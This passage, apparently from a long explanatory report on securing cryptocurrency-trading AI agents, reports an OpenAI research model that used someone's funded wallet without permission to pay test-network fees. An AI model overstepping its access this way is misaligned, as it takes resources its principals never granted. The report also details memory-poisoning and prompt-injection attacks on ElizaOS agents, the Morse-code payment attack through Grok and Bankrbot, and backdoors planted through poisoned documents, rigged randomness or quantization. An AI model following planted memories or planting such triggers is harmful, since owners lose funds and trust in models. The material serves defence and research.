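where p is the user's request, d is outside data, k is fixed background knowledge and h is the history of earlier conversations and actions. The model reads all four as one text. If the prompt is 4,080 tokens long, the owner may have written only a few hundred of them, and the model has no reliable way to tell the owner's instructions from similar words on a web page.

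| Input | Who can influence it | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | The data supplier, or large traders in a small coin | The agent buys too high or sells too low |
| Web pages and posts | Anyone who can publish | The agent follows a planted instruction |
| Messages | Anyone who can write to the agent | The agent pays a stranger |
| Stored memory | Earlier users, or anyone with access to the database | The agent redirects later payments |

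Some attacks need no planted instruction. Patlan and colleagues describe an attacker who buys a coin, uses many fake accounts to praise it, and sells once trading agents that follow social media have pushed up the price.

The Princeton-led team studied ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. Bots built with it managed more than $25 million in total. ElizaOS keeps the wallet's private key away from the model. To make a payment, the model calls a plugin, a separate program that signs the transaction. The model therefore can't reveal the key, but an attacker who persuades it to call the plugin can still move funds.

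### Planting a false memory

The researchers connected an ElizaOS agent to an account on X and to a wallet containing test currency. They replied to one of the agent's posts with a request for a small payment, and the agent sent it. They repeated the attack on Ethereum's main network, where the agent sent real money. Marking outside text as data, and telling the model not to follow instructions in it, stopped this attack.

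Their next attack got around that defence. ElizaOS keeps its conversations with all users, on all platforms, in one database. On the chat platform Discord, the researchers sent the agent a message containing a made-up conversation in the format of its own records, followed by a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered only the question but stored the whole message. The planted text was now part of the agent's own history, so the warning about outside data no longer applied to it. When another user later asked the agent on X to send someone ether, the agent sent it to the researchers' address instead. An intruder with access to the database could also edit the history directly, as the researchers did on a test network.

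CrAIBench measures how often such attacks work, using 166 tasks and 685 attacks involving transfers, trades, votes and digital collectibles. The main experiment tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 135 multi-step tasks, with the same malicious text placed either in outside data or in memory. The researchers gave the outside-data version an advantage by wrapping it in an urgent message that named the user and the model.

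With the strongest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, attacks through outside data almost never worked, but attacks through memory succeeded 55.1% of the time. Telling the models to ask the user before any payment gave little protection when the false memory was subtle, such as a record that the user had already approved.

Retraining Qwen2.5-14B on about 5,200 examples, some of which contained false memories, worked much better. In a test with simpler, one-step tasks, successful attacks fell from 103 of 121 (85.1%) to two (1.7%). The retrained model also carried out the user's real request in 85.1% of the attacked cases, up from 44.6%.

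A success rate of 1.7% may still be too high for a wallet, because an attacker can try again at almost no cost. If each attempt had an independent 1.7% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 40 attempts.

All of these models date from early 2025 or before. Newer ones probably resist both kinds of attack better, since the stronger models in the study resisted them better than the weaker ones. But *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams still broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026, one of them through poisoned memory.

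### Losses on record

AIXBT, a bot that comments on cryptocurrency markets, lost 55 ether, worth about $100,000, on 18 March 2025. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) quotes its maintainer as saying that the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation" and that someone had broken into the bot's dashboard. OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025) says instead that malicious prompts triggered the transfer. Both accounts can be true if the intruder used the dashboard to give the bot instructions as its operator would, in which case the model would have run correctly on a prompt from someone who had no right to give it.

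A larger loss followed in May 2026. Bankr lets people trade by writing plain-language instructions to a program called Bankrbot, including in public posts on X. It automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* describes how an attacker posted a payment instruction in Morse code. Grok decoded it in a public reply that tagged Bankrbot, and Bankrbot sent the attacker three billion DRB coins from Grok's wallet, worth $155,000 to $200,000. Bankr's developer later said 80% of the money had come back.

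Neither program had to malfunction for this to happen. Grok translated a text, and Bankrbot carried out an instruction from the account that controlled the wallet. A proof of inference for each model would have been valid.

Bankr had already faced this danger in March 2025, when Grok's replies made Bankrbot create new coins until the developers stopped it from responding to Grok (OECD, *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions*, 2025). According to CryptoSlate, an earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored Grok's replies for this reason, but the developers left that rule out when they rewrote the software.

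On 19 May 2026, two weeks after the Grok loss, an attacker got into 14 Bankr wallets. According to Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System*, the founder of the security company SlowMist suspected that the attacker had again exploited Bankrbot's trust in Grok, while one victim thought the attacker had obtained private keys some other way. Bankr told victims to abandon the affected wallets and create new ones, which suggests that it also feared the keys had been stolen. It promised to refund all losses.

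A gateway can cause similar losses by changing the model's answer on its way to the agent. *Researchers Warn Malicious AI Agent Routers Can Steal Crypto* (Frances) reports that one router in the study of 428 took ether from a researcher's wallet, and that some malicious ones waited for 50 or more calls before acting, so a short test would miss them. A proof of inference would help in these cases because the altered answer would not match it.

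An agent can also misuse a wallet when no attacker is involved. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that OpenAI asked an internal research model to update a trading app on 26 June. The model needed coins to pay fees on an Ethereum test network. After failing to get free ones, it used someone's funded wallet without permission. The coins had little real value. No filter on the model's inputs would have prevented the misuse, because nobody had planted anything in those inputs.

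### Limits that the model can't override

A rule outside the model can make a bad payment impossible, whereas defences inside the model only make it less likely. Xia and colleagues describe such a rule as a function P(a, t, s) that returns "allow" or "deny" depending on the agent a, the transaction t and the current state s of the blockchain.

An ordinary Ethereum account can't apply such a rule, because anyone with its single private key can sign any transaction. A smart contract can instead hold the money and check each payment, for example against a daily limit and an expiry date for the agent's key. Creating a basic smart-contract account costs about 18 times as much as an ordinary transfer. Xia and colleagues also found that only two of 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI agents were final, so many projects still invent their own security rules.

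Suppose a wallet holds $10,000, the contract allows $200 a day, and the owner checks the account once a week. An attacker with complete control over the prompt could take at most $1,400 before the owner noticed, but only if neither the agent nor a stranger can raise the limit. Grok's wallet held a membership token that gave it wider transfer rights on Bankr. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, the attacker had reportedly sent it that token.

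An owner can also restrict payments to approved recipients. This would have blocked the transfer from Grok's wallet, and Bankr's documentation already described such a setting. But a list of approved recipients doesn't prevent bad trades on an approved exchange, and Patlan and colleagues consider it impractical for people who often pay new addresses.

Separate approval means the agent prepares a transaction and the owner confirms it elsewhere, such as on a phone. The phone should show the actual recipient and amount, since the agent's description may repeat what an attacker told it. If the agent makes dozens of payments a day, the owner will probably start approving them without looking. Asking for approval only above a certain amount reduces this problem.

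A data supplier can sign each price together with the time, and the agent's software can then reject anything unsigned or old. This stops a gateway from altering prices, but a signed price can still be wrong. Xia and colleagues cite a $1.78 million loss at the lending service Moonwell, caused by a misconfigured price source. An agent that reads the open web also can't require signatures, because most pages and posts have none.

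Signing is not enough to protect the agent's memory, because software that signed everything the agent stored would also have signed the false conversation from Discord. Each record also needs a label identifying its author, so that a stranger's message can't later be mistaken for an instruction from the owner.

| Defence | Possible loss if the attacker controls the prompt | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
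| Spending limit in a contract | The limit, in each period | Repeated small thefts |
| Approved recipients only | No direct payment to the attacker | Bad trades on approved exchanges |
| Separate approval | None, if the owner reads each request | Careless approval |
| Signed data and labelled memory | The whole balance | Wrong prices, unsigned web pages |
| Retraining the model | The whole balance | Repeated attempts |

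A spending limit plus approval for larger payments is a sensible minimum for most agents. Signed data and retraining are worth adding because they reduce how often an attacker reaches those limits.

### Triggers hidden in the weights

Even a sabotaged weight file has a valid hash. The sabotage could be a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. An attacker who knows the trigger for a trading agent's model could put the trigger in a web page or message for the agent to read.

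Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a trigger by chance. With Qwen2.5-32B's vocabulary, a particular three-token trigger would appear in about one in 860 billion random prompts of 4,080 tokens.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable even to someone who deliberately searches for them. In one example, a bank hires a company to train a loan-approval model. The company could plant a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the requested amount, and then sell approvals to applicants.

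"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a backdoor that works for any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The trainer adds a check for a digital signature hidden in small details of the input. Without the private key, a tester can't feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. Seeing some inputs that trigger the backdoor doesn't help anyone make new ones. This guarantee covers only testers who query the model, so someone who inspects the weights might find the added check.

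Another construction is undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's initial random numbers. Distinguishing the result from an honestly trained model would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The proof covers two simple kinds of model, including a network with a single hidden layer.

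Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume it may contain a backdoor. Their stronger result means that a clean backdoor scan is weak evidence when the trainer had the skill and motive to hide one, though it doesn't show that a trainer could hide a backdoor equally well in a 64-layer language model.

### Poisoned documents and open training runs

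An honest model provider may still publish a model with a backdoor, because language models learn from text that strangers wrote. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

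The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't weaken the effect. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which for this model would have meant about 600 times as much poisoned text.

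When Souly and colleagues retrained Llama-3.1-8B to obey harmful requests that included a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the researchers had planted it.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, so a backdoor that makes an agent empty a wallet might need more documents. The experiments also covered only models with up to 13 billion weights, less than half the size of Qwen2.5-32B.

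Open training runs, in which strangers contribute data or computing, make such an attack easier. If 1,000 people each supplied 10,000 documents, one of them could reach 250 poisoned documents by tampering with 2.5% of their contribution. An inspector who read 20 random documents from that person would see no poisoned ones about 60% of the time. The attacker could also register 250 fake identities and submit one poisoned document under each.

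Some open training runs accept weight changes that contributors compute on their own machines. An auditor can repeat the computation to check that a change follows from the contributor's data. If the contributor also chose the data, the change can be correctly computed and still be harmful.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who plants a backdoor only by falsifying the answers in training examples can't keep its trigger rule as secret as a cryptographic key. The model has to learn the rule from the attacker's examples, so a defender with the weights and the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same training.

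Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with this. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When the rule was a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

The defender still needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and may have none until after an attack. Kaneko's result also does not cover attackers who tamper with the weights or the randomness directly, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions. Backdoors may therefore be harder to reconstruct in an open run that accepts changes to the weights than in one that accepts only documents.

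### Sabotage that appears after compression

Many operators of home GPUs serve compressed models to save memory. Compression rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values. If the allowed values were whole numbers, every weight between 2.5 and 3.5 would become 3.

An attacker can exploit the rounding of weights during compression by training a malicious model and then retraining it to behave well, while keeping each weight within the range that rounds to the same value. The published model passes its tests, but compressing it restores the malicious behaviour. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) demonstrated the idea on image classifiers.

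Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, extended the attack to GGUF, a family of compressed formats used by popular programs for running models at home. GGUF adjusts its allowed values to fit each block of weights, so the attacker can't calculate the exact ranges, but they found that approximate ranges were good enough. They tested three models in nine formats, and one sabotaged model could target all nine.

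| Hidden behaviour | Increase after compression |
|---|---|
| Writing insecure code | 88.7 percentage points |
| Inserting chosen content into answers | 85.0 percentage points |
| Refusing harmless requests | 30.1 percentage points |

The person who compresses the model and the host that serves it can both be completely honest.

Compression alone is usually not dangerous. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) cites a study in which 4-bit compression largely preserved models' trustworthiness, though good scores on ordinary tasks could hide the remaining risks. The paper also shows that an attacker may need only a disguised adapter, a small file of extra weights, rather than control of the main weights. A host's commitment should therefore cover any adapters as well as the model.

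This kind of sabotage is easier to find than a secret phrase, because the compressed model misbehaves on ordinary requests. Testers can catch it by evaluating the exact file the host will serve. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) also proposes a way to remove such backdoors by adding and subtracting differences between versions of the weights.

Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B is also a rounded copy, so safety tests on Alibaba's 16-bit original don't necessarily apply to the answers that users receive with a proof.

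### Evidence about a model's origin

With signed provenance, everyone who makes or changes a model signs a record of what they did. Alibaba could sign the hash of Qwen2.5-32B, and a volunteer who compresses the model could then sign a statement identifying the original file, the program they used and the resulting file. If the program always gives the same result, anyone can repeat the compression and compare hashes.

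This would expose a host that downloaded an altered copy under a familiar name. It would also show whether someone had retrained the model, which, as Ansari points out, can remove built-in safeguards. But in the attack by Egashira and colleagues, the first party in the chain is the attacker, so every signature would be genuine. The record would then mainly help investigators find out who was responsible.

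A proof of training would go further by showing that the weights came from a stated algorithm and a committed set of data. According to figures collected in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), Kaizen takes 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image model with ten million weights, so 10,000 steps would take about 102 days. Qwen2.5-32B has more than 3,000 times as many weights as that model.

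Even a practical proof of training would leave two gaps. The proof would still be valid if the committed data contained 250 poisoned documents. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that the trainer could also plant a backdoor through the random numbers used in training. They suggest that the verifier supply these numbers, that the trainer prove it drew them fairly, or that several servers generate them jointly.

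### Testing a model that outsiders can't see

Despite its name, zkLLMPoT, short for zero-knowledge proof of training for large language models, doesn't prove how a model was trained. It proves the result of a test on a committed model:

1. The auditor decides what to measure and which scores are acceptable.
2. The trainer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the trainer.
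4. The trainer runs the model on them and proves the score without revealing the weights.

The order prevents the trainer from adjusting the model to the test. The score can measure how well the model predicts a text, how differently it treats two groups, or how it responds to harmful requests.

| System | Model | What one proof covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Image model, 10.1 million weights | One training step | 882 seconds |
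| ZKAudit | Image model, 3.5 million weights | One training step | 328 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | Four language models, 1.1–1.5 billion weights | A test on 512 tokens | 41–59 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | Language model, 13 billion weights | A test on 512 tokens | 131 seconds |

Checking a zkLLMPoT proof takes less than half a second, and the proofs for the smaller models are 17 to 20 MiB. Committing to the 13-billion-weight model would take about half an hour, but the trainer only has to do it once. A test with 1,000 texts of 512 tokens would take about 36 hours on one GPU. These figures are somewhat uncertain because Liang and colleagues added up measurements of separate operations instead of timing complete proofs.

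A test is inference on the auditor's questions, so other proofs of inference could also be used. Solberg's prover is about 28 times as fast per weight and token, though it ran on different hardware and doesn't hide the weights. An open-weight model doesn't need such a proof, because any auditor can download it and run the test.

A good score is little evidence that a model has no backdoor unless the auditor happens to include the trigger in the test. Liang and colleagues warn against reading their certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety or origin.

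The score is also useful only if the tested model answers users. To establish this, the auditor publishes the commitment with the score, and each user checks that the proof for their answer refers to the same commitment. On an attested host, the measured code can instead contain the hash of the tested weights.

A certificate for a tested model may not apply to the model a host serves. zkLLMPoT and Solberg's system commit to weights in different ways, so a user of both would need further evidence that the two commitments refer to the same model. The two systems may also round the weights differently, which would make the tested and served models slightly different. A host can also change a model's behaviour with a hidden instruction, so the certificate should state which instructions and settings the auditor used.

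The auditor also has to be honest, because leaking the questions before the trainer commits to the weights could help a bad model pass. Drawing the questions at random from a large pool after the commitment would make this harder, and a blockchain could supply the random number. The trainer could still prepare for the whole pool if it leaked, so the auditor would have to keep replacing the questions.
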